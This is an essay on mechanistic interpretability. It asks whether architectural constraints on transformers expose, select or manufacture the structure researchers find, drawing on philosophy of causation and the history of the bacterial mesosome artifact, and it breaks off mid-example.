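# Architectural constraints on neural networks as interventions and as measurement instruments

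## Constrained networks and the conclusions drawn from them

An architectural constraint restricts the form of a neural network throughout training, for example by limiting its connections, its activation function or the paths along which information can travel. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer the computations inside neural networks, sometimes impose such a constraint because it makes the resulting network easier to understand. Many of them then draw conclusions about ordinary networks, which were trained without the constraint. Whether those conclusions are valid depends on how the constraint affected training, which researchers often cannot determine from the constrained network alone.

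A constrained network is one trained under such a restriction. A standard network has the usual design and is the kind of network the conclusion is about. It also has restrictions, since somebody chose its width, depth and activation function, but it lacks the one under study.

### Inside a transformer

Most of this research uses transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the steps in current notation. The network first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Apart from a rescaling step,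 a layer turns the stream $x$ into $x' = x + \text{attention}(x)$, then into $x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head multiplies the stream at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and the earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to take a weighted average of the values, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that a head's work therefore has two separable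 parts, with the queries and keys determining which positions it reads from and the value and output matrices determining what information it moves.

The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear activation function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the width of the stream. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation.

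The entries of all these matrices are the network's weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts its training text. A random seed fixes the starting weights and usually the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, even when their losses are nearly the same, so a finding from a single run may apply only to that run.

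### Why the parts are hard to read

Anyone with a neural network's weights can calculate everything it does, but it is much harder to work out the mechanism, meaning the internal steps that turn a given kind of input into an output. Many individual neurons are poor units for this analysis, though they are the obvious place to start. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and the paper reports that the problem is especially severe in transformer language models.

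Researchers would instead like to find features, which are roughly properties of the input that the network represents, such as a word being plural or the text being inside a quotation. Nobody has a satisfactory exact definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions and write with one in mind, but say they are not very attached to it. They usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations, with the feature more strongly present the further the activation vector reaches in that direction.

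This picture permits superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so that they interfere slightly. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold five features if some overlap is acceptable. If the five directions are spread evenly around the plane, neighbours lie 72 degrees apart, and a reading along one picks up about 31 per cent of its neighbour's strength (the cosine of 72 degrees). This false signal is small, and a threshold can filter it out as long as few features are active at once.

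*Toy Models of Superposition* trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored extra features by using directions that were not all perpendicular. A linear network, which lacked the final activation function, never stored extra features.

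Language models have a plausible reason to do the same. By layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers hold about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, on the estimate in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and all of them communicate through that stream. Still, the direct demonstration comes from tiny networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues themselves call it very unclear what to generalise to real ones. Nor are neurons always hopeless. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. (A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train afterwards to rewrite activations in terms of a larger set of mostly inactive units.)

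A second, less often mentioned obstacle is that the individual axes of the residual stream have no particular meaning. Rotating them and adjusting the neighbouring matrices to match leaves the network's function unchanged. The same is true of the value vectors inside an attention head. MLP neurons lack this freedom because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which singles out their axes. Some constraints work by singling out axes where a standard network has no preferred ones.

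### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a small set of a network's parts and connections that, according to some researcher, carries out one behaviour. The best-known example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer transformers. Suppose a text contains "Marta Olsen" and later "Marta" again. A head in the first layer has already recorded at "Olsen" that the preceding token was "Marta". At the second "Marta", a head in the next layer has a query that matches this record, so it attends to "Olsen" and raises that token's score as the next token. The circuit needs two heads in different layers, so it does not occur in one-layer models.

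Circuits can be defined at different levels of detail. The parts of the induction circuit are whole attention heads. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) defines a part, or node, as a single neuron or a single channel, where a channel is one coordinate of an attention vector or of what a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. A connection, or edge, is a single nonzero weight.

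Researchers usually check a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching off part of the trained network to see what changes. If the circuit is right, ablating everything outside it should leave the behaviour intact, and ablating the circuit itself should destroy the behaviour. Zero ablation sets activations to zero, mean ablation sets them to their average over a body of text, and counterfactual ablation, also called activation patching, replaces them with their values on an alternative input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the three methods on one 32-billion-parameter model and finds the same overall pattern with each. Counterfactual ablation lowered accuracy most, which is unsurprising because its replacement values push the model toward a wrong answer.

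Passing such a check does not settle how faithful a circuit is, that is, how well it describes what the network actually does beyond giving the same output. Gao and colleagues use mean ablation throughout, but they say that it measures faithfulness imperfectly.

### Kinds of constraint

Researchers have placed constraints on almost every part of the design:

- **Weights.** Gao and colleagues force most weights to zero, in their sparsest models all but about 1 in 1000.
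- **Activation function.** The softmax linear unit, a replacement for the usual MLP activation function, raised the share of neurons that people could quickly interpret from 35 to 60 per cent. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, adds a function of this kind where attention normally has none, passing each head's value through a sigmoid that squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1.
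- **Information paths.** Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the residual stream into a token stream, which only attention can update, and a context stream, which only the MLP blocks can update. They can also stop heads from exchanging information.
- **Whole components.** The transformers in which Elhage and colleagues found induction heads had no MLP blocks at all, and at most two layers. GPT-3, their example of a large model, has 96 layers and both kinds of block.

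All four constraints are in place while the network learns its weights, unlike a tool such as the sparse autoencoder, which researchers apply after training and which doesn't change the weights.

An architectural constraint is seldom applied alone. Oskin's sigmoid adds no parameters and looks like a very small change, but the readable designs also train under two extra pressures, one that makes a channel respond to few contexts and one that pushes its value towards 0 or 1. Any effect attributed to "the constraint" is therefore an effect of the sigmoid and these pressures together.

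### Three claims and the evidence for them

Researchers usually argue from constrained networks to standard ones in three steps. They train a constrained network, find a mechanism in it, and then make a claim about standard networks. For example, Elhage and colleagues trained transformers without MLP blocks and found induction heads in them, but did not apply this finding to larger models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then proposed that induction heads, or circuits much like them, account for most in-context learning in large models, where in-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text.

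Research on constrained networks can support claims about the constrained network itself, about what the constraint does to training, or about standard networks. A paper can easily shift from one kind of claim to another, though each requires different evidence.

A claim about a constrained network can be tested on that network alone. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026), which builds a restricted transformer at the scale of GPT-2, describes its features as native to the model's computations by construction, a claim about that model only. Kerce and Fox ablated each of their network's two streams and found that removing the token stream raised the loss by 36 per cent, against 9.5 per cent for the context stream, which is decent evidence that their network relies more on the token stream. Such claims can still be wrong in ordinary ways. Kerce and Fox also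 say that filling the token stream with random vocabulary does more damage than zeroing it, which they interpret as a sign of meaningful learned structure, but their own figures show a smaller rise in loss for random vocabulary (28 per cent) than for zeroing (36 per cent).

Measuring a constraint's effect on training requires a second network trained the same way without it, and preferably several seeds of each. Kerce and Fox report that isolating the heads completely raised the loss from 2.42 to 2.62, about 8 per cent. Their comparison network allowed free exchange between heads but still had two separate streams. Separating the streams raised the loss by about 3 per cent in another experiment, which used a different vocabulary and limited exchange between heads. Each comparison isolates one restriction, which is good practice, but neither includes a transformer free of both.

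In Oskin's experiments, the position of the constraint decided whether there was any structure to read. The first design tied each head's output to the vocabulary, so that anyone could read off the tokens it promoted, but during training the heads collapsed to a constant that ignored the input. With the constraint on the value instead of the output, between 44 and 62 per cent of channels responded selectively to context across five designs. The language-model scores come from one seed at one size, so small differences from the baseline mean little, but the collapse is too large to put down to noise.

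If a constraint can change what training produces, a mechanism found under it may exist only because of the constraint. A claim about standard networks therefore needs further evidence, and that evidence has to come from standard networks. Many constrained networks are also possible standard networks. For example, a transformer with most of its weights at zero is one setting of an ordinary transformer's weights, and a transformer without MLP blocks computes the same function as one whose MLP blocks output only zeros. This shows that a standard network could contain the mechanism, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce it.

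Oskin does take the further step, arguing that the common view of attention heads reflects the basis (the choice of axes) in which researchers read them and is weak evidence about attention itself. On that view, few heads do anything one can name, apart from some that track punctuation or position. Oskin cites the percentages above as support, but they come from heads with a sigmoid and extra training pressures. An ordinary head's value vector can be rotated freely, so it has no individual channels that could match the readable ones. At best it has corresponding directions, which someone would have to find. The conventional network in the same paper does not settle the question. When it produced the word "worst", its attention heads, read through the vocabulary, ranked that word below 44,000th. That result would occur whether the heads had readable directions in some other basis or none at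 all.

Olsson and colleagues handle the same step more cautiously. They studied 34 transformers throughout training, performed more than 50,000 ablations of heads, and graded their evidence by type of model. They rate the evidence that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLP blocks, and medium and only correlational in large models. They also altered the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different point in training, and the timing of in-context learning shifted with them. This intervention supports a claim about training, and it makes the larger hypothesis more credible without establishing it for the largest models.

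Much of the confusion comes from the word "expose". When Kerce and Fox write that their design exposes internal structure, they can be taken to mean the structure of the network they built. But in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, Kerce (2026) claims that architectural interventions "can expose hidden modularity", and "hidden" implies that the modularity already existed in networks without the intervention. Measurements of the altered network cannot establish that on their own.

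## Two readings of a constraint, as intervention and as measurement

Anyone who claims that a constraint exposes hidden structure is treating it as a measuring instrument, and the constrained network as evidence about mechanisms that standard networks have anyway. The same constraint can also be read as an intervention, an experimental treatment that changes what training produces. The constrained network is then evidence about what the constraint does.

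### What makes a change an intervention

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward defines an intervention on a variable $X$ with respect to an outcome $Y$ as, roughly, a change to $X$ that can affect $Y$ only through $X$. He goes through the definition again in *Causation and Manipulability*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Suppose $X$ is a barometer reading and $Y$ is a storm. The two are correlated because air pressure affects both. If somebody sets the needle by hand, without regard to the weather, the correlation disappears, which shows that barometer readings don't cause storms. If the person first checks the air pressure and sets the needle to match, the correlation survives, but the manipulation no longer counts as an intervention.

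Woodward's definition places four conditions on a manipulation $I$:

- M1: $I$ alone determines $X$, so that the usual causes of $X$ have no say.
- M2: $I$ does not cause $Y$ directly, by a route that bypasses $X$.
- M3: Nothing that causes $I$ also affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
- M4: $I$ leaves every other cause of $Y$ as it was, apart from those on the path from $I$ through $X$ to $Y$.

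A drug trial violates M2 if being given a pill makes patients recover, because recovery will then follow the drug even when the drug itself does nothing. When all four conditions hold, the causal effect of changing $X$ from $x'$ to $x$ is the expected value of $Y$ with $X$ set to $x$, minus its expected value with $X$ set to $x'$. This effect may depend on the other causes of $Y$, so it is always relative to a set of background circumstances.

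### What makes an interaction a measurement

According to Eran Tal's *Measurement in Science* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have no agreed definition of measurement, though most take it to involve interacting with a concrete system to represent it in abstract terms. The claim that a structure would have existed without the constraint needs a stricter definition, in which measurement is an interaction whose result depends in a known way on a state that exists without the interaction. This realist definition is close to the one Denny Borsboom proposed for psychological tests, under which a test is valid for an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the result.

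The words "in a known way" allow for disturbance. A measuring rod changes length with temperature, so its readings are slightly wrong until someone corrects them with the equation for thermal expansion. Tal distinguishes an instrument's indication, such as a mark on the rod, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object based on a model of how the instrument, the object and their surroundings interact. By this standard, a constraint could distort a mechanism and still be a good instrument, as long as someone knew how the constraint distorted it.

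Measuring and intervening often go together. Ian Hacking, in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), counted the ability to intervene with a theoretical entity as a reason to believe that it exists. Ablation both measures and intervenes, because the researcher learns about a circuit by switching it off. But ablation acts on an existing network, whereas an architectural constraint helps determine which network training produces.

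### Training as a function

One can write training as a function, $W = T(A, D, s)$, which takes an architecture $A$, a body of data $D$ and a random seed $s$ and returns a set of trained weights $W$. (Settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps belong in it too, and here they count as part of $T$.) Let $A_0$ be the standard architecture and $A_c$ the same architecture with a constraint added. Let $m(W)$ be 1 if the trained network contains some mechanism and 0 if it doesn't. On the intervention reading, the quantity of interest is

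$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_s\big[m(T(A_c, D, s))\big] - \mathbb{E}_s\big[m(T(A_0, D, s))\big],$$

the share of constrained runs that contain the mechanism minus the share of standard runs that do.

The formula averages over seeds because no single network exists under both conditions. Reusing a seed doesn't solve this, because the two architectures may have matrices of different shapes, and even when the shapes match, the runs start to diverge as soon as training begins. The formula therefore compares populations of networks, which may not show how the constraint affected individual runs. If the mechanism appears in half of the constrained runs and half of the unconstrained runs, the constraint may have made no difference to any run, or it may have switched every run from one solution to another.

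The measurement reading instead requires a map $\varphi$ that takes a mechanism in $T(A_c, D, s)$ to the corresponding mechanism in $T(A_0, D, s')$. The map must also be stable, meaning that the same $\varphi$ works for new seeds and preferably for new tasks. If a researcher has to inspect both networks and work out a new correspondence each time, they learn nothing from the constrained network that they couldn't already see in the standard one.

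The word "expose" is misleading here because a measurement requires an interaction with the thing measured, and a constrained network never interacts with a standard one. The constrained network does not take the standard network's activations as input, and altering the standard network would not change the "reading". A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, meets this requirement, and so does a sparse autoencoder.

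The constrained network and the standard network have causes in common, including the data, the training method and whatever the two architectures share. One can therefore be informative about the other, much as a barometer helps forecast a storm because it measures air pressure, which affects the weather. What a constrained network learns might reflect a fact about the task, for example that one solution is much easier to learn than the alternatives, and the same fact might determine what standard networks learn. The measurement reading is therefore defensible in an indirect form, but someone has to show that the two networks share such a cause.

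### Fat-handed constraints

An architectural constraint satisfies M1 easily, because the researcher decides whether a network has separated streams and training cannot override that decision. The other conditions are harder to meet, because a constraint usually changes several causes of the mechanism at once. Such a manipulation is called fat-handed.

Most constraints reduce a network's capacity, the range of functions it can represent. They also change optimisation, because the gradients that guide training flow through different connections, and the network may learn faster, more slowly or less reliably as a result. The final loss usually changes too. Any of these changes could alter the mechanism, even if the part of the constraint that interests the researcher had no effect.

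Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form at a particular stage of training. A constraint whose only relevant effect is to slow training would therefore delay them. A researcher who compared constrained and standard networks after the same number of steps could then find induction heads only in the standard ones and wrongly conclude that the constraint prevents them.

Matching the networks on loss instead of steps would not solve this, because M4 requires all the other causes to stay fixed and matching on loss changes the amount of training. Kerce and Fox, for instance, could in principle have trained their network with isolated heads for longer, until its loss matched that of the comparison network or stopped improving. But it would then have had more training than the comparison network.

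How much this matters depends on what $X$ is. If $X$ is the presence of the constraint, then the lost capacity and the changed optimisation lie on the path from $X$ to $Y$, and swapping one architecture for the other is a good intervention. It supports the conclusion that the constraint as a whole changes the mechanism. If $X$ is the separation of information into streams, then the swap also affects $Y$ through the lost capacity, and M2 fails, as it does in the trial where the effect comes from taking a pill rather than from the drug in it. Interpretability researchers usually want the narrower conclusion that separation changes the mechanism, because the separation, not the lost capacity, is supposed to make the network readable.

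Some comparisons don't support even the broad conclusion. In Oskin's experiments, $X$ has to be the combination of the sigmoid and the extra training pressures. Comparing the attention-only transformers of Elhage and colleagues with GPT-3 would be worse, because the two also differ greatly in depth. If someone's constrained networks are also small because of a tight computing budget, M3 fails too, since the budget affects the mechanism through size as well as through the constraint. A matched twin, trained identically except for the constraint, would remove these differences but would still have more capacity than the constrained network.

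$m$ raises another difficulty. To calculate $\Delta$, researchers must also detect the mechanism in standard networks, and they use constraints because standard networks are hard to read. Suppose they find a circuit in nine of ten constrained networks and in one of ten standard networks. The constraint may have made the circuit more common or just easier to notice, so the intervention reading depends on a measurement. Microbiologists spent years on the same kind of ambiguity.

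### The mesosome

Bacteria are so small that a light microscope shows little of what is inside them. An electron microscope has the resolution, but it works in a vacuum, so biologists have to prepare the cells first. In the 1950s and 1960s they mostly did this by fixing the cells with osmium tetroxide, a chemical that stabilises their contents, and cutting them into very thin slices.

According to *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (Nanninga, 2023), a memoir by one of the microscopists involved, a refined fixation procedure from 1958 gave reproducible images of the interior of bacteria. In 1960 Philip Fitz-James described a membranous body in the middle of the bacterium *Bacillus megaterium* and called it a mesosome. Others had seen similar bodies earlier, and Woutera van Iterson, who ran the Amsterdam laboratory where Nanninga worked, supposed they were the bacterial version of mitochondria.

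Biologists soon proposed a function for the mesosome. Antoinette Ryter's serial sections of *Bacillus subtilis* led to a model in which mesosomes attach the bacterial DNA to the cell membrane and then divide, which allows the copied DNA to separate. In *Mesosomes in Escherichia coli*, Pontefract, Bergeron and Thatcher (1969) also reported clearly defined mesosomes after osmium fixation, and proposed that two of them, one at each pole, divide the nucleus. By the end of the 1960s, the structure was reproducible and had a place in theories of cell division, but both could have been true even if mesosomes did not exist in living cells.

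Around 1967 Nanninga began to study *B. subtilis* by freeze-fracturing, which involves freezing living cells, breaking them open in a vacuum, depositing metal on the broken surface and examining the metal replica. The method doesn't require chemical fixation. Nanninga found no mesosomes in cells prepared this way, but they appeared when he fixed the cells with osmium before freezing them.

This test is strong because Nanninga used freeze-fracturing in both cases and varied only the fixation. He was intervening on one step of a measurement to find out whether that step produced the result. He recalls that his conference talks met with disbelief and sometimes open hostility. He closed his 1971 paper by recommending "some care" in interpreting chemically fixed material, which he now says was a softened version of his real opinion.

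The result did not settle the matter, because a structure can be present without being seen. Higgins and Daneo-Moore (1974), in *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes*, studied a fourth species, *Streptococcus faecalis*, and saw mesosomes about 92 per cent less often in freeze-fractures of unfixed cells than in fixed ones. They thought the mesosomes were probably still there but hard to see, because the break in unfixed cells probably tended to run across them. They also ruled out the possibility that fixation created mesosomes through a period of unbalanced synthesis in the dying cell, since both fixatives they tried stopped all the synthesis they measured. The chemicals could still have rearranged existing membrane. An intermediate hypothesis was that undisturbed cells contain precursors that become visible mesosomes only after fixation or some other injury.

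The case against the mesosome grew as further experiments showed that the fixatives directly damage bacterial membranes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology*, microbiologists and electron microscopists had concluded by the mid-1980s that the mesosome was an artifact. Microscopy had also improved. Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues (1983), in *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, sectioned frozen cells with no fixation, staining or dehydration. Cutting severely damages frozen material, but the damage always follows the direction of the cut. Because this disturbance affects the reading in a known way, they could recognise it and allow for it.

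### How microbiologists knew

Philosophers have argued about which kind of reasoning was decisive here, and their disagreement bears directly on constrained networks. One candidate is robustness, the principle that a result deserves belief when independent methods agree on it. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that robustness fails in the case of the mesosome. *Defending Robustness* (Culp, 1994) summarises his argument: for 15 years microscopists treated images from various preparation techniques as support for mesosomes, then decided that the techniques had produced the mesosomes.

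Rasmussen also thought the research was circular, a problem the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenter's regress. Scientists trust a result because the instrument is reliable, but they judge the instrument reliable because it gives the right results. Culp replied that Rasmussen had read too little of the literature. *Defending Robustness* sets out her fuller reading, in which the more robust body of data ultimately went against mesosomes and microscopists were right to reject them for that reason.

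Culp's defence requires a way to measure which of two conflicting bodies of evidence is more robust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody has produced one. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejected the appeal to robustness altogether. He argued that if microbiologists had reasoned that way, they would never have accepted mesosomes. He thinks they asked whether the process behind the images was reliable. They first judged that it was, and later showed by experiment that the preparation itself produced mesosomes. Marcel Weber (2005) similarly held that microbiologists had demonstrated an ordinary causal relationship between fixation and the appearance of mesosomes.

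Hudson and Weber seem to be right about this, at least for judging constraints. Thin sections and freeze-fractures both showed mesosomes in osmium-fixed cells, but their agreement was weak evidence that mesosomes were real, because both kinds of specimen had gone through the same fixation. Several constraints might likewise yield the same circuit because they all force a network to use few connections. A researcher learns more by varying only the suspect step.

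Independent evidence can also break the regress. Nanninga mentions that frozen yeast cells could resume growth after thawing. This is evidence that freezing preserves living structure, and it doesn't depend on what anyone hoped to see in the images. Research on constrained networks needs similar evidence. Without it, people may trust a constraint because it yields readable circuits, then use that trust as their reason to believe in the circuits.

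The microbiologists had an easier problem in one respect. Every fixed cell had been unfixed a moment earlier, so there was a definite fact about how the chemical had changed it. A constrained network has no earlier unconstrained state, because the constraint is in place from the first step of training.

Some preparation effects distort real structures instead of creating false ones like the mesosome. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* (2021) describes how fixation shrinks endosomes, which are real compartments in animal cells. In rapidly frozen human cells they are round and swollen, while chemical fixation turns them into irregular ovals with broad tubes sticking out, although the length of their outer membrane stays the same. A biologist who knows this can still learn about endosomes from fixed cells. Similarly, a constraint could still work as a measurement if it distorted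 structure that networks have without it, but not if it created the structure it appeared to reveal.

### Keeping the claims apart

Reading a constraint as an intervention supports conclusions about training, such as that the constraint makes some mechanism more common for a given dataset and network size. Reading it as a measurement supports conclusions about standard networks, within the range where someone has checked the map. One experiment can support both kinds of conclusion if it uses different parts for the intervention and the measurement.

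*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) provides an example by removing a restriction of standard transformers. Normally, a transformer turns its final activations into scores with a single matrix multiplication, which is linear. Saurez, Lee and Har replaced this step with a small MLP and trained the network to divide numbers modulo 97 (in arithmetic that wraps round at 97, as a clock does at 12). Earlier research found that transformers trained on such problems arrange their representations of numbers in a circle. With the MLP in place, the circle appeared for some random seeds but not for others.

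The intervention replaces the linear step with an MLP. It supports the claim that the circle is not inevitable once the readout can be nonlinear. But the intervention is fat-handed, because the MLP can also do part of the calculation itself. The absence of a circle could therefore be due to either this extra processing or the loss of a linear readout.

In the same experiment, Saurez and colleagues also took a measurement by training a linear probe on the network's activations. They blocked the probe's errors from influencing the network, so the activations would have been the same without it. In a run with no circle, the network answered about 95 per cent of held-out problems correctly and the probe about 20 per cent. They call this a failure, and for a readout it is, though guessing would score only about 1 per cent. In the runs that did develop a circle, the probe succeeded. These results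 apply to the networks the probe was attached to and don't show what a transformer with the usual readout contains.

To use a constrained network as an instrument for studying standard ones, researchers would have to show that its readings vary with the facts about standard networks. The constrained network does not strictly have to resemble them. In microscopy, for example, mesosomes are an artifact that chemical fixation is known to produce, but they can still be informative. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* (2022) reports many mesosome-like structures in *B. subtilis* treated with a toxin and few in untreated cells, and interprets them as a sign of damage to the cell membrane. Both groups were fixed, so fixation cannot explain the difference between them.

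With invented numbers, suppose that researchers train many networks on each of three tasks and record the share that contain a certain mechanism:

| Task | Standard networks | Under constraint A | Under constraint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 50% | 90% | 30% |

Constraint A has a large effect on training, making the mechanism 40 percentage points more common on every task. If that offset also holds on new tasks, A is a good instrument for measuring how common the mechanism is in standard networks, because we can subtract 40 points from its reading. Constraint B has no effect on average, but its reading is 30 per cent regardless of how common the mechanism is in standard networks, so it gives no information about them.

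Structure that follows from the architecture alone is an extreme case of B. In Kerce and Fox's network, only attention can update the token stream, whatever the training data or seed. Observing this in the trained network therefore provides no evidence about what a standard network learns.

Researchers can estimate a constraint's effect by comparing constrained and standard networks on a single task. To check the constraint as a measurement instrument, they need several tasks on which the standard networks differ. A researcher who ran only task 2 would find that constraint A distorts the result and constraint B does not, and would probably choose B.

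## When structure counts as exposed, selected or manufactured

A structure that appears in nearly every constrained network may also be present in standard networks, may be one of several structures they could contain, or may be missing from them. To tell these cases apart, let $q_c$ be the share of constrained runs that contain the structure and $q_0$ the share of standard runs that do, with both sets of runs using the same data and training method. $\Delta$ compares these two shares. Suppose $q_c$ is close to 1, since researchers seldom build theories on a structure that rarely appears.

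- The structure is exposed if $q_0$ is also close to 1 and some fact about the standard networks singles it out from rival descriptions of them.
- The structure is selected if standard networks leave the choice open. Some standard runs may arrive at it and others at an alternative, so that $q_0$ is well away from both 0 and 1. Or several descriptions may fit every standard run equally well, and the constraint favours one of them.
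- The structure is manufactured if $q_0$ is close to 0, even after allowing for changes of axes that leave a network's function as it was.

The boundaries are a matter of degree. A structure found in 3 per cent of standard runs could be classed as a rare solution or as a manufactured one. The labels apply to particular claims, so the same constrained network can expose one feature and misrepresent another. The definitions also don't refer to the loss, so a constrained network that predicts text as well as a standard one may still have structure that the standard one lacks.

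### Two features and an unknown rotation

A two-unit hidden layer in a standard network might hold two independent features, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its activations are a rotation of these features, $h = Rs$. The next step is a matrix multiplication, so no axes have a special role in the network's function, as in the residual stream. A researcher who sees only $h$ wants to recover the directions along which the layer stores $s_1$ and $s_2$.

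Variances and correlations don't help, because under every rotation both units have variance 1 and correlation 0. A sparsity constraint might. Say it favours the pair of perpendicular axes whose readings, $u_1$ and $u_2$, have the smallest average total size, $\mathbb{E}|u_1| + \mathbb{E}|u_2|$. Suppose that each feature is 0 on 90 per cent of inputs and otherwise equals $\sqrt{10}$ or $-\sqrt{10}$ with equal probability, which gives it variance 1. Exactly one feature is then active with probability 0.18, and both are with probability 0.01. If the chosen axes lie at an angle $\varphi$ from the original ones, up to 45 degrees, a single active feature adds $\sqrt{10}(\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi)$ to the total and two active features add $2\sqrt{10}\cos\varphi$. The average is

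$$\sqrt{10}\,\big[0.18(\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi) + 0.02\cos\varphi\big] = \sqrt{10}\,(0.20\cos\varphi + 0.18\sin\varphi).$$

This is lowest at $\varphi = 0$, where it is 0.63, compared with 0.85 at 45 degrees. The constraint therefore recovers the original axes. They are exposed because the standard network's activations already favoured them. The order and sign of the features remain unknown, since swapping two axes or flipping one leaves the total unchanged. Their scale is known only because the example fixed the variance.

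*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) states a more general result from independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals. If the sources are independent, none is constant and at most one is Gaussian, then any rotation that does more than reorder them or flip their signs produces components that are not independent.

With two Gaussian features of equal variance, the constraint has nothing to find. Every reading is again Gaussian with variance 1, whatever the angle, so its average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ and the total is 1.60 for every pair of axes. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) makes the same point for any number of Gaussian sources, which one can rotate freely without changing the distribution of the data. The rotated readings are still uncorrelated, and for Gaussian variables, as *Identifiability of overcomplete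 independent component analysis* (2024) notes in its proof, that is enough to make them independent. More data wouldn't help. If a constrained network nevertheless has one definite pair of axes, the constraint or the random seed chose them, and the structure is selected. (The equal variances matter. If one feature varied more than the other, the cloud of activations would be longer in one direction, and that direction would mark a feature.)

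Repeating the training would often distinguish the two cases, because the sparse features would give the same axes every time and the Gaussian ones would not. But agreement between runs doesn't prove exposure, because a constraint that is itself biased toward certain axes would return them every time, however arbitrary they were.

Even when the data determine the original axes, a given constraint may select different ones. Suppose each feature is spread evenly between $-\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}$. This distribution is not Gaussian, so the theorem applies. But the sum of the coordinates' absolute values averages 1.73 along the original axes and 1.63 along axes rotated by 45 degrees, so the sparsity constraint selects the rotated axes. A report of two independent features along those axes would describe something that the standard network doesn't contain.

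Statisticians had this argument long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Factor analysis summarises many measurements, such as test scores, by a few underlying factors, and Varimax is a popular way to rotate those factors so they are easier to read. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) shows that Varimax can recover the true factors if they are leptokurtic, meaning more sharply peaked and heavier-tailed than a Gaussian. This contradicts the conventional view that such a rotation only changes the description. Sparse factors are leptokurtic, and researchers can check for leptokurtosis in the data. Rotating to readable axes can therefore be statistical inference, but that depends on how the factors are distributed, not on how readable the result is.

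The difference between exposed and selected structure also narrows in practice because researchers have limited data. The usual measure of tail weight is the kurtosis $\kappa$, the average fourth power of a variable with mean 0 and variance 1. It equals 3 for a Gaussian and 10 for the sparse features above. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sample size sufficient for Varimax to find the rotation. As $\kappa$ approaches 3, this sample size grows roughly in proportion to $1/(\kappa - 3)^2$, so halving the distance from 3 roughly quadruples it, although nobody knows whether the bound is tight. If features are only slightly non-Gaussian, a real experiment might never find their true axes.

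When the distribution alone does not identify the sources, other information can help. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* mentions two examples, statistics that change over time and correlation over time. Two Gaussian features of a text could therefore have recoverable axes if, say, one changed from word to word and the other persisted for paragraphs. A constraint that did not use word order would select axes that one using it could have exposed.

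### Three features in two dimensions

In the rotation example, the layer's contents were fixed and the constraint only determined their axes. A constraint that operates during training can also change what the layer stores. For example, a network might have to compress three independent features into two units and then reconstruct them. Each feature equals 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. This setup simplifies the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which active features could take any value between 0 and 1.

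The network computes $h = Wx$ and then $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x)$, where ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0. Set the three features 120 degrees apart:

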